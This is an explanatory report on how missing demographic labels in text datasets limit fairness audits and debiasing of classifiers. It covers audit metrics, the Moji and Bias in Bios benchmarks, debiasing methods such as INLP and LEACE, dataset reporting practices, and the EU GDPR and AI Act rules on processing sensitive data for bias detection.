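# Missing demographic labels in text datasets, and how they limit fairness audits and debiasing

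## What group labels are and where audits and debiasing need them

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. Social media companies use classifiers to find hate speech, and recruiters can use them to identify people's occupations from online biographies. Developers train a classifier on a dataset of texts already marked with the correct category, then test it on other texts marked the same way.

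Such a program can make more errors for some groups of people than for others. It may flag harmless posts by Black users more often than harmless posts by white users, or recognise male surgeons from their biographies more reliably than female surgeons. A *fairness audit* measures such differences. *Debiasing* is any change to data, training, representations or outputs intended to reduce them.

Fairness audits and debiasing normally depend on group labels. A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability, on which a law or a fairness standard restricts discrimination. A *group label* is the recorded value of that attribute for one person or one text, such as the word "female" in a column beside a biography. Most text datasets have no such column, so auditors have no groups to compare and most debiasing methods lack one of their inputs. Some researchers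 would ask people for the information, some would infer it from names or dialect, and others object to inference and prefer to test altered texts or to train without labels.

### Author, annotator and target

Suppose a Muslim woman writes on a social network, "We hijabis are a menace on the bus before nine." Researchers collect the post and pay an annotator, a man with no religion, to rate it. He does not know who wrote it, takes it for an attack on Muslim women and labels it hateful.

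A dataset could record three sets of demographics for this post. The *author attributes* are the writer's (female, Muslim). The *annotator attributes* are the rater's (male, not religious). The *target attributes* describe the group the post is about (Muslim women). The post is a joke because its author belongs to that group.

Author attributes let an auditor check whether a moderation system removes posts by some groups more readily than posts by others. They can also affect which label is correct. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, note that whether a racial slur is hate speech depends partly on the speaker's race. Annotator attributes let an auditor examine whose judgement the classifier has learned, and whether raters from another group would have labelled the same posts differently. Target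 attributes show whether the system misses more of the abuse aimed at some groups, or treats the mere mention of a group as abuse. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, cite toxic-comment detectors that made the second error, with unusually high false positive rates for words such as "gay" and "homosexual".

Demographic labels for a text's annotators cannot replace labels for its author. Huang and colleagues point out that the Wikipedia Talk corpus, a widely used collection of comments from the encyclopedia's discussion pages, has demographic information about its annotators but none about its authors. A researcher can use it to test whether men and women rate comments differently, but not whether a classifier flags women's comments more often than men's.

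### What an audit computes

Most audits of classifiers start from two rates. For a hate speech detector, the *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of hateful posts that the system flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that it flags by mistake. An auditor computes each rate separately for every group $g$:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_g = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{hateful}, g), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_g = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{harmless}, g)$$

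Take 1,000 harmless posts from each of two groups of authors.

| Group | Harmless posts | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| B | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Both | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |

The *false positive rate gap* is 10 points. A harmless post from group B is twice as likely to draw a flag.

Without the group column, only the last row remains, which gives an overall rate of 15%. The 300 errors could be split evenly between the groups, for no gap, or they could all fall on one group, for a gap of 30 points in either direction. This range assumes the auditor still knows that each group wrote half of the posts. If the group sizes are missing too, the 300 flagged posts could be every harmless post that a small group wrote, and the gap would be 100 points.

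*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) sets out the common fairness standards, which combine the two rates in different ways. *Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. *Equal opportunity* requires only equal true positive rates. *Demographic parity* ignores the correct answer and requires the system to give the positive verdict equally often to each group. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) repeats a standard objection to demographic parity. An employer who hires at the same rate from two groups, but selects carefully from the first and at random from the second, satisfies this standard while choosing more unsuitable people from the second group.

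*Worst-group accuracy* is the system's accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, rather than a comparison between groups. On the harmless posts in the table, accuracy is 90% for group A and 80% for group B, so worst-group accuracy is 80%, while the average is 85%. Calculating worst-group accuracy also requires the group label column.

With more than two groups an auditor needs a way to add up the differences. Huang and colleagues use the false positive equality difference,

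$$\mathrm{FPED} = \sum_{d} |\mathrm{FPR}_d - \mathrm{FPR}|,$$

where $d$ runs over the groups and the plain FPR is the overall rate. In the example it comes to |10 − 15| + |20 − 15| = 10 points, the same as the gap. With two groups it always equals the gap, because the overall rate lies between the two group rates. With more groups there are more terms to add, so an FPED over five ethnic groups is not comparable with one over two.

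In their English hate speech data, face-analysis software inferred each author's race from profile photographs. A recurrent neural network had an FPED of 0.063 between white and non-white users. BERT, a language model from Google, had an FPED of only 0.009, but it was a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 70.5% against the recurrent network's 89.8%. It also scored 0.581 on a measure of ranking ability where guessing scores 0.5. A system that barely distinguishes hateful from harmless posts has little room to do so unequally, so the gap is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

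Annotators' mistakes also distort these rates, even when every author's group is labelled correctly. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that annotators are more likely to label tweets as hate speech when the tweets contain African American English words. Suppose annotators had wrongly labelled as hateful 100 of the 200 harmless posts that the system flagged in group B. An auditor who trusts those labels would count 900 harmless posts in group B and 100 false positives, a rate of 11.1%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 10 points to about 1 without any change to the system.

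### The two usual benchmarks

Research on debiasing text classifiers needs datasets with demographic labels, and there are few. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* notes that experiments have largely used a handful of benchmarks, including Bias in Bios and a set of sentiment-labeled tweets often called Moji.

The tweets come from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) uses this corpus to test debiasing. The classifier predicts whether a tweet is happy or sad, and the right answer comes from emojis that the researchers removed from the text. The group label comes from a dialect model that predicts an author's race from their location and the words of the tweet. Elazar and Goldberg kept only predictions with confidence above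 80%, and used African American English and Standard American English as proxies for non-Hispanic Black and non-Hispanic white authors.

Nobody in this benchmark stated their race, and the label depends partly on the same text that the classifier takes as input. Elazar and Goldberg themselves call the data an extreme case in which language is highly predictive of the attribute. A method that does well on the benchmark has reduced differences between two ways of writing, but the benchmark can't show whether it has reduced differences between Black and white people who write alike. The usual training set is also artificially skewed, with 80% of the happy tweets in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. Researchers built in this skew so that the classifier would learn to use dialect as a shortcut.

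Bias in Bios is closer to a real task. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched a large public crawl of the web for lines that begin with a name, followed by "is a" or "is an" and an occupation. They collected 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The classifier predicts the occupation from everything after the first sentence.

The gender labels come from the pronouns in the biographies. The researchers call gender "(likely) self-identified" because people usually write such biographies themselves, in the third person, or have someone who knows them do it. They add that a binary label erases people who fit neither category, and that they cannot be sure the subjects wrote the texts. The label therefore describes the subject of the biography, who may not be its author. Later papers tend not to make this distinction. For example, *Systematic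 Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* describes the label as author gender.

The measure here is the TPR gap for each occupation. For nurses, this is the share of female nurses whom the classifier recognises as nurses minus the share of male nurses. Later work usually condenses the 28 gaps into their root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap in women's favour rose with the proportion of women in the occupation, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 for three types of classifier. They also proved that this pattern makes existing imbalances worse. For example, if an occupation is 30% female and a classifier recognises 60% of its women and 80% of its men, women make up about 24% of the people it correctly recognises.

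The same study tested the most obvious remedy, deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" before training. The gaps shrank, but their correlation with the proportion of women only fell to between 0.71 and 0.74. Other words still carried information about gender. The researchers could discover this because they had saved the gender label before scrubbing the text. If the biographies had arrived already scrubbed, the classifier would have had much the same bias, but nobody could have measured it this way.

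### Where debiasing uses the label

Ordinary training needs a text $x$ and its correct category $y$, and standard debiasing also needs a group label $g$. For example, users who add a dataset to fairlib, an open-source library of 14 debiasing methods, have to supply inputs, target labels and protected labels. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fairlib*, write that access to protected attributes in training is "the same data assumption made by all debiasing methods". This is accurate for the methods that most of the literature compares, but some methods don't use these labels, and the paper lists one as a direction for future work.

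Shen and colleagues also write that, except in toy datasets, they use only attributes that users have identified themselves. This seems to conflict with their statement that the tweet benchmark's race label is based on language use.

**Reweighting** needs group labels to count the texts in each group. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) describes a version that divides the training set into cells, one for each combination of category and group, and weights every text by the inverse of its cell's share of the data. In the tweet benchmark, happy tweets in African American English make up 40% of the training set and happy tweets in Standard American English 10%. Each tweet therefore gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5 in the first cell and 1/0.1 = 10 in the second, so the two cells have the same total weight.

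Balancing reduces the TPR gap much more when the cells combine group and category. Balancing Bias in Bios by gender alone reduced the gap only from 16.0 points to 15.6. Balancing every combination of gender and occupation cut it to 7.4 points but lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 74.7%. A compromise, which balances the genders within each occupation but keeps the occupations' sizes unchanged, gave a gap of 9.7 points and 79.4% accuracy.

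A cruder alternative discards texts until all cells are the same size. This loses much of the data when a group is rare, and all of it when a cell is empty. In the counts that *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* gives for Bias in Bios, the smallest cell, female rappers, has 88 biographies. Cutting all 56 cells to that size would keep 4,928 of some 257,000 biographies.

**Adversarial training** puts the label into the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. In the version of Elazar and Goldberg, an encoder $h$ turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and a classifier $c$ predicts the category from that vector. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the group label from the same vector. Meanwhile the encoder and the classifier learn to minimise

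$$L(c(h(x)), y) - \lambda\, L(\mathrm{adv}(h(x)), g),$$

where $L$ measures error and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The minus sign means that any change to the encoder which increases the adversary's error counts as an improvement. The ideal result is a vector that is useful for the task and useless for guessing the group. Without $g$ there is no second term, and the procedure collapses into ordinary training.

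Checking whether adversarial training has removed group information also requires group labels. On the tweets, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which is chance level for two groups of equal size, so the method seemed to have worked. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a fresh network of the same design to predict the race labels from the finished vectors. It was correct 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training. They advised against relying on the method to remove sensitive features.

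Debiasing is also harder when some labels are missing. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* adds economic status to Bias in Bios as a second attribute, but only 28% of the biographies then have both labels, and standard adversarial training can use only those. The workaround is to train the adversary on the labelled biographies and the main classifier on all of them, which somewhat worsens the balance between accuracy and fairness.

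**Projection** methods edit the vectors after an encoder has produced them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It proceeds in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group label from the vectors.
2. Find the directions in the vector space that this classifier uses, and remove them from every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none can beat a guess of the commonest group.

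Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 such classifiers on Bias in Bios with BERT vectors. The TPR gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The protection holds only against linear classifiers. In a separate experiment on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

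Two later methods replace the rounds of training with a single calculation. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which computes the covariance between the vectors and the group labels and deletes the directions where it is largest. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, supplies the theory for this approach. Let $X_i$ be one component of the vector, and let $Z_j$ be 1 for members of group $j$ and 0 for everyone else. Then

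$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z_j = 1)\,\big(E[X_i \mid Z_j = 1] - E[X_i]\big).$$

The covariance is zero exactly when the group's average equals the overall average. The paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, this holds for every group and every component. LEACE achieves it with the smallest possible average change to the vectors:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - E[X])$$

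Here $W$ rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, $P$ picks out the directions that covary with the group label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Only $P$ depends on the group label, but the label is essential because computing a group's average vector requires knowing which texts belong to the group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses LEACE as its main method for erasing an attribute across a whole dataset, and notes that for an attribute with two groups, LEACE removes at most one direction.

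The proof concerns what a linear classifier can recover, not whether error rates are equal. On Bias in Bios, LEACE cut the TPR gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the occupation classifier on the edited vectors. A likely reason, which Ravfogel and colleagues had already described, is that gender can be unrecoverable over the whole dataset but still recoverable among the nurses. They addressed this by fitting each round of INLP on the members of a single occupation, so the developer needs group labels for enough people in every occupation.

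Projection has an advantage where labels are scarce, because a developer can calculate it from labelled texts and then apply it to any text, labelled or not. Shao and colleagues report that SAL needs a relatively small amount of attribute data, so a labelled sample might be enough if it resembles the rest of the texts.

**Group-specific thresholds** change the score cut-off for each group without changing the classifier. Suppose the detector in the earlier example gives each post a score from 0 to 1 and flags everything above 0.5. The operator could raise the cut-off for group B until only 100 of its 1,000 harmless posts exceed it, which closes the false positive rate gap. More hateful posts from group B would also go unflagged, so an operator who wants equalized odds has to check the false negative rate too.

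Debiasing methods that use group labels at prediction time need the most labels. Reweighting, adversarial training and projection need them only during training. Group-specific thresholds need them to choose the cut-offs and again for every new post, because the system has to know which cut-off applies. Models with a separate component for each group, such as the "gated" model in *Balancing out Bias*, also need labels both in training and for every new post. On the tweets, the gated model alone had a larger TPR gap than a plain classifier (65.2 points against 31.0). Combining it with reweighting reduced the gap to 13.8, compared with 21.5 for reweighting alone. A platform that wanted this gain would have to hold a group label for every user who posts.

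## How often text datasets record demographics, and why most do not

Even in hate speech research, where the need for group labels is obvious, few datasets have them. Several teams have reviewed the published datasets and counted what the creators report, but most of the demographic counts in these reviews cover the annotators, and very few cover the people who wrote the texts.

### Annotators

Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages. They started with a public catalogue and used Google Scholar to find newer datasets. The creators of 78 of these datasets report no annotator demographics.

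| What the creators report about annotators | Datasets | Share of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| No demographics | 78 | 58% |
| Age | 33 | 24% |
| Gender | 33 | 24% |
| Language | 32 | 24% |
| Education | 18 | 13% |
| Nationality or other location | 18 | 13% |
| Occupation, income or similar | 10 | 7% |
| Sexual orientation | 6 | 4% |
| Political leaning | 3 | 2% |

Wang and colleagues give no count for race or religion, though both can matter a great deal. For example, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, recommend that the creators of any dataset on Islamophobia report at least their annotators' religion.

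Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 datasets published between 2016 and 2020. They found no information about who the annotators were for 27 datasets, very little for 24 (such as whether the annotators were native speakers), and detailed information for 12. Only four of those 12 were in English.

The share with no information is 43% in the older review and 58% in the newer one, but this doesn't show that reporting has got worse, because the two teams used different criteria. Their samples also overlap, since Wang and colleagues started from the catalogue that Vidgen and Derczynski launched. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers natural language processing (NLP) as a whole and found that reporting on annotators improved between 2018 and 2025, though authors still often left out socio-demographics. The team used a language model to extract the details of 2,667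 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The model's agreement with the researchers' own final labels was only 0.606, where 1 is perfect, but human readers agreed with each other no better (0.585).

All these figures probably overstate how many datasets an auditor could use. A paper can report that half of its annotators were women while the dataset does not identify which ratings are theirs. Most creators also merge each text's ratings into a single label, by simple majority in 48 of the datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed. If they publish only the merged label, auditors cannot check whether men and women disagreed.

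### Authors

Vidgen and Derczynski also looked for information about the people who wrote the texts. They found full descriptions for only four of the 63 datasets, and all four consist of texts written for research. In three, specialists in countering hate speech wrote hateful posts. In the fourth, children acted out a cyberbullying scenario in class.

Missing information about authors can hide problems more basic than a gap between groups. In 2016, Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published one of the most cited hate speech datasets, a collection of racist, sexist and neutral tweets. Vidgen and Derczynski cite a later finding that two people wrote 70% of its sexist tweets and one person wrote 99% of its racist ones. Even with a correct race label for every author, the true positive rate on racist tweets would mostly measure how well a classifier recognises one person's writing.

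Location should be among the easier author attributes to recover, because many users state it in their profiles. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to recover it for datasets in English, Arabic and Spanish. Fifteen of the English datasets used Twitter, and the researchers obtained tweet IDs for nine of them, covering 155,974 tweets. Twitter returned some location data for 64,057 of these tweets, and the researchers could assign a country to 50,116, or 8% of all posts in the English datasets they surveyed. The figure was 27% for Spanish and 52% for Arabic.

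Tonneau and colleagues found that most of the English-language authors they could locate were in the United States or the United Kingdom. They also found that no creator of an English dataset reported both where the posts came from and where the annotators came from. Many named only the crowdwork website that supplied the annotators. For one English dataset, 48% of these annotators were from Venezuela.

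### Targets

Target attributes are easier to record, since the text often names the group it is about. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets published up to March 2022. For 64% of them, the definition of hate or the method used to build the dataset mentions at least one target group. Race is the most common (38%), followed by gender (35%) and religion (32%). Age, disability and social class are rare.

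Yu and colleagues examined 15 widely used English datasets more closely. For seven of them, the creators define hate in terms of particular groups but don't label which group each post is about. Yu and colleagues suggest that creators leave out these labels because adding them takes extra time and money, and because many benchmarks only require a system to separate hateful posts from the rest.

Researchers can add target labels later from evidence in the text, but the results are imperfect. Yu and colleagues searched for targets with a list of keywords, and the search found the right target in 21 of the 33 posts checked by hand. Human annotators miss targets too. In *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022) searched 18,948 online comments that annotators had not linked to gender or sexual orientation. They looked for some 14,000 related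 concepts and found matching terms in 575 comments (3%). In one example, none of ten annotators connected a comment on gender dysphoria with LGBT+ people. The 3% is approximate because some matches were false, including matches on common words such as "serve".

### Collection and annotation

Most hate speech datasets are built by searching for words rather than by sampling people. Wang and colleagues found that 73 of their 135 datasets used keywords to select posts, and 70 took posts from Twitter (now X). *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) describes how Waseem and Hovy built their dataset. They searched for common slurs against minorities, noted which terms often appeared in hateful tweets, and used those terms to collect about 136,000 tweets over two months, of which they annotated 16,914.

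A search like this returns matching posts regardless of who wrote them. Each post comes with a public profile, which may include a name, a picture and a location, but Twitter profiles have no field for race or religion, so researchers never receive these attributes. They also seldom have contact with the users. According to Vidgen and Derczynski, most researchers don't ask users for explicit consent and treat posting in public as implied consent. A consent request would have been a natural place to ask about demographics.

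Researchers recruit their annotators, so they can give them a demographic questionnaire. They can ask even about sensitive attributes. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), for example, uses two datasets that include annotators' race, sexuality and political ideology. But these questions are easy to omit in crowdwork, where researchers post small tasks on a website for strangers to complete. The ratings come back without demographics unless the researchers added the questions.

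### Data statements

In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed that creators publish a *data statement* with every language dataset, a structured description of how the dataset came about that includes the demographics of the speakers and the annotators. They argued that annotators should be included because people's social position affects how they perceive the texts they label.

Data statements are voluntary. Vidgen and Derczynski tried to write partial ones for the 63 datasets they reviewed, but few of the original papers contained enough information for an adequate statement. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, introduced a Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022 to encourage fuller reporting. A checklist can prompt authors to report demographics only if they collected them.

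Even a complete data statement would not give an auditor demographic labels for individual posts. It might report that 60% of the authors were women, which would warn users that the sample is skewed, but not which posts those women wrote.

### Anonymised releases

Creators who publish a dataset usually try to protect the people in it. Wang and colleagues describe two common methods. The first is to publish only each post's ID number and label. Other researchers then have to request the text from the platform, a step called *rehydration*, and they can't get it if the author has deleted the post. The second is to publish the text but remove anything that identifies the author.

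*The End of the Rehydration Era*, by Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues, reviewed 26 English and German datasets of abusive tweets and found that eight shared only tweet IDs. Besides privacy, one reason was that Twitter's terms prohibited researchers from publishing full collections of tweets. Dataset creators who shared the text often removed the tweet IDs and replaced usernames and links with placeholders.

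Anonymisation protects people who never agreed to be in a hate speech dataset. A "hateful" label next to a real account could damage its owner's reputation, and the label may be wrong. For example, an annotator might mistake a Muslim woman's joke about hijabis on the bus for an attack. If the dataset were published with her username, strangers could see her listed among people who abuse Muslims. Usernames would also help harassers find the people mentioned in abusive posts.

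Anonymisation also makes it impossible to audit a dataset by author group later, except by guessing each author's group from the text. To learn an author's race or religion, an auditor has to ask the author or look at their profile, and both require the link between text and account that anonymisation removes. Some posts, such as the joke about hijabis, reveal their author's religion and gender, but most do not.

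Dataset creators could record group labels first and then remove identifying details, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with gender in Bias in Bios. Hate speech researchers rarely have such labels to record, and data protection law limits what they may store. Extra labels also weaken anonymity, because each one reduces the number of people who could have written a post.

### Deleted posts and closed platforms

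Publishing only IDs preserves the link to the account, but only while the post is online and the platform lets researchers retrieve it. For example, Waseem and Hovy released their dataset as 16,907 tweet IDs. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* reports retrieving 16,202 of the tweets, or 96%. Some years later, Assenmacher and colleagues could retrieve only 64% of the neutral tweets and 50% of the racist and sexist ones. Across the 12 abusive-language datasets they tested, the median share still retrievable was 69% for all posts and 54% for harmful ones.

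These losses can distort an audit's results as well as shrink its sample. Vidgen and Derczynski think overt abuse probably disappears sooner than covert abuse. If so, the remaining hateful posts are harder to detect than the original set, and a classifier's true positive rate will be lower than on the full dataset. If one group's posts also disappear faster than another's, the measured gap between the groups can change even though the classifier hasn't. *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* reports that an attempt to replicate an influential study of violent tweets produced significantly different results after tweets had been deleted.

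The remaining posts have also become harder to access. Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Assenmacher and colleagues put the new price of retrieving tweets by ID at $100 a month for up to 10,000 tweets. At that rate, retrieving one dataset on their list, with 79,894 tweets, would take eight months and cost $800.

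Huang and colleagues built their multilingual corpus while access to Twitter data was still free. They requested 16 published datasets and obtained seven, downloaded the tweets and their authors' profiles, and inferred demographics from the profiles. Few researchers could afford to do this on a large scale at Twitter's 2023 prices.

European law may reopen some of this access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a lecture by the social media researcher Katrin Weller, describes this duty as helpful but not a perfect solution. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and researcher access obligations. It gave the company six months to carry out the plan, according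 to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026), so the deadline is January 2027.

The rules now also cover Reddit, another common source of hate speech data, which the Commission added to its list of very large platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In September 2026, Boutopoulou argued that researchers in the UK still need better access.

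X's plan covers public data, according to TeleSíntese's *X, de Elon Musk, se curva à Lei de Serviços Digitais europeia* (2026). Such access could let researchers retrieve posts and profiles again and build new corpora, as Huang and colleagues did. They would still have to ask users for their race or religion, or infer it.

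## What data protection law allows

Asking users for their race and inferring it from their posts both count as processing personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 6 requires a legal basis for any processing, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Article 9 also bans the use of *special category data*, the most sensitive kinds of personal data, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Ethnicity is special category data, so an auditor comparing ethnic groups has to satisfy both articles.

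### Which attributes Article 9 covers

The notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* list the special categories as data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, race and ethnicity, religion and other beliefs, politics, and trade union membership, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Disability usually counts as health data, according to the European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*.

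| Attribute | Special category data? |
|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes |
| Political opinion | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes |
| Disability | Usually, as health data |
| Sex | No |
| Age | No |

Under the GDPR, a company needs only an Article 6 legal basis to compare false positive rates for men and women, but it also needs an Article 9 exception to compare them for Black and white users.

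The Article 9 ban matters most for author attributes, because researchers can ask annotators for consent but rarely have contact with authors. It rarely applies to a target label such as "attacks Muslims", which normally describes a group rather than an identifiable person.

Even a corpus without a demographic column can contain special category data. A joke that begins "We hijabis", for example, reveals its author's religion. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that if data is collected in bulk without separating sensitive items from the rest, the GDPR's Article 9 ban on processing such data covers the whole set when it contains at least one sensitive item. On that reading, almost any hate speech corpus built in the EU needs an Article 9 exception even before anyone adds a group label.

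### Inferred attributes count

The leading case on inference is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required an ethics commission to publish officials' private interests online, and one official objected because his entry included his spouse's name. The Court found that the name could indirectly disclose his sexual orientation, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), so Article 9 applied. According to Out-Law's *EU court*, data are special category data if someone could learn a sensitive fact from them by comparison or deduction.

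Under later judgments, an auditor cannot avoid the ban by arguing that a guess from a surname is only a probability, or that a wrong guess reveals nothing. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, although the customer might have been buying for someone else. In the Meta case, the Court held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

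Taken literally, this reasoning could turn any list of names into special category data, since many names suggest ethnicity or religion. The Court has not set a clear limit. That uncertainty is little help to an auditor whose purpose is to infer ethnicity.

The EU's AI Act also restricts inference from photographs. Article 5 bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A company that ran face-analysis software on its users' profile pictures, as Huang and colleagues did for research, would risk breaking this rule.

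### The main exceptions

Explicit consent is the simplest exception. The person must agree freely to a specific use after learning what it involves, and can withdraw later. This works for a survey of volunteers, but not for a corpus of old posts whose writers the researchers can't reach.

Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. It might apply to the hijab joke if its author posted it from an open account. The Court reads this exception narrowly, and in the Meta case it required a deliberate choice to make the information available to everyone. A user who publishes her name has not made public the ethnicity that a model predicts from it.

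Article 9's remaining two exceptions, for substantial public interest and for scientific research, apply only when the processing is based on an EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim and contains safeguards. An auditor therefore cannot rely on the public interest exception unless such a law covers bias audits, as the EU's AI Act does.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Most duties in the AI Act of 2024 concern *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the *deployer*, who uses it. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for harmful biases and correct any they find. Its fifth paragraph allowed these providers, in exceptional cases, to use special category data for this purpose.

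Article 10(5) never took effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted it six days earlier, on 27 July, and put a broader Article 4a in its place. Six conditions carry over to the new article:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for detecting and correcting the bias.
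2. Technical measures limit re-use of the data, and state-of-the-art measures protect security and privacy, including *pseudonymisation* (replacing names and other identifiers with codes).
3. Only authorised people, bound by confidentiality, have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
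6. Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have sufficed.

Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions. The processing must also be strictly necessary to address biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

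Under the express terms of Article 4a, the extension creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty, but the same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products such as medical devices. The permission in Article 4a applied at once, so that providers could start testing early.

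### The dispute over "strictly necessary"

The European Commission's draft of November 2025 would have set a lower bar. It let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where "necessary", and everyone else where "necessary and proportionate". In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the extension beyond high-risk systems in principle, because undetected bias can harm more people than the audit data would, and because no list of high-risk systems can include every harmful one. But they asked lawmakers to restore strict necessity for everyone and to limit the use of sensitive data outside high-risk systems to sufficiently serious biases.

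The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE, 2026) also asked for the strict test and criticised the lack of independent oversight. So did two European networks, Equinet for equality bodies and ENNHRI for human rights institutions, in a joint statement attached to College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). They said that collecting sensitive data during development, to find bias before release, and collecting them later, to audit a system, can both be legitimate, but that each needs its own justification.

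The lawmakers restored the word "strictly" throughout. They named the harms that justify processing outside high-risk systems and gave an example the data protection bodies had requested: a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. They didn't set an explicit threshold for how serious those harms must be.

Several campaign groups still opposed the result. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, argues that Article 4a will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It calls pseudonymisation too weak for detailed personal data, because AI tools can re-identify people. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* objects that using sensitive data is only one of many ways to tackle discrimination. The European Disability Forum points out that organisations can use people's data without their consent and will often judge for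 themselves whether that use is necessary.

The disability forum also writes that civil society and human rights bodies did not call for the change, and it cites Equinet and ENNHRI's warning about large-scale collection. But the two networks "generally endorse" the extension. They objected mainly to the safeguards, and the final text adopted their central demand.

EDRi's complaint about oversight is stronger. It notes that systems outside the high-risk class escape most of the AI Act's requirements, which makes misuse harder for regulators to find. The GDPR still applies in full, and the EDPB and EDPS stress that data protection authorities supervise this processing. But Article 4a does not require prior approval, so an authority might see a company's reasons only if it asks for the records, perhaps after a complaint from someone who has learned that the audit took place.

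### A worked case: auditing a hate speech classifier

Suppose a social network in the EU wants to know whether its hate speech classifier flags harmless posts by Black users more often than harmless posts by white users. The company built the classifier itself, so it is both the provider and the deployer. Content moderation is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company must rely on the extension in Article 4a.

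Its purpose seems to fit, because wrongly removing posts restricts freedom of expression, and doing so at different rates by ethnicity may amount to discrimination. The article stresses cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This can happen in moderation if the company trains its next classifier on posts that the current one removed, so that the current one's errors feed into the next.

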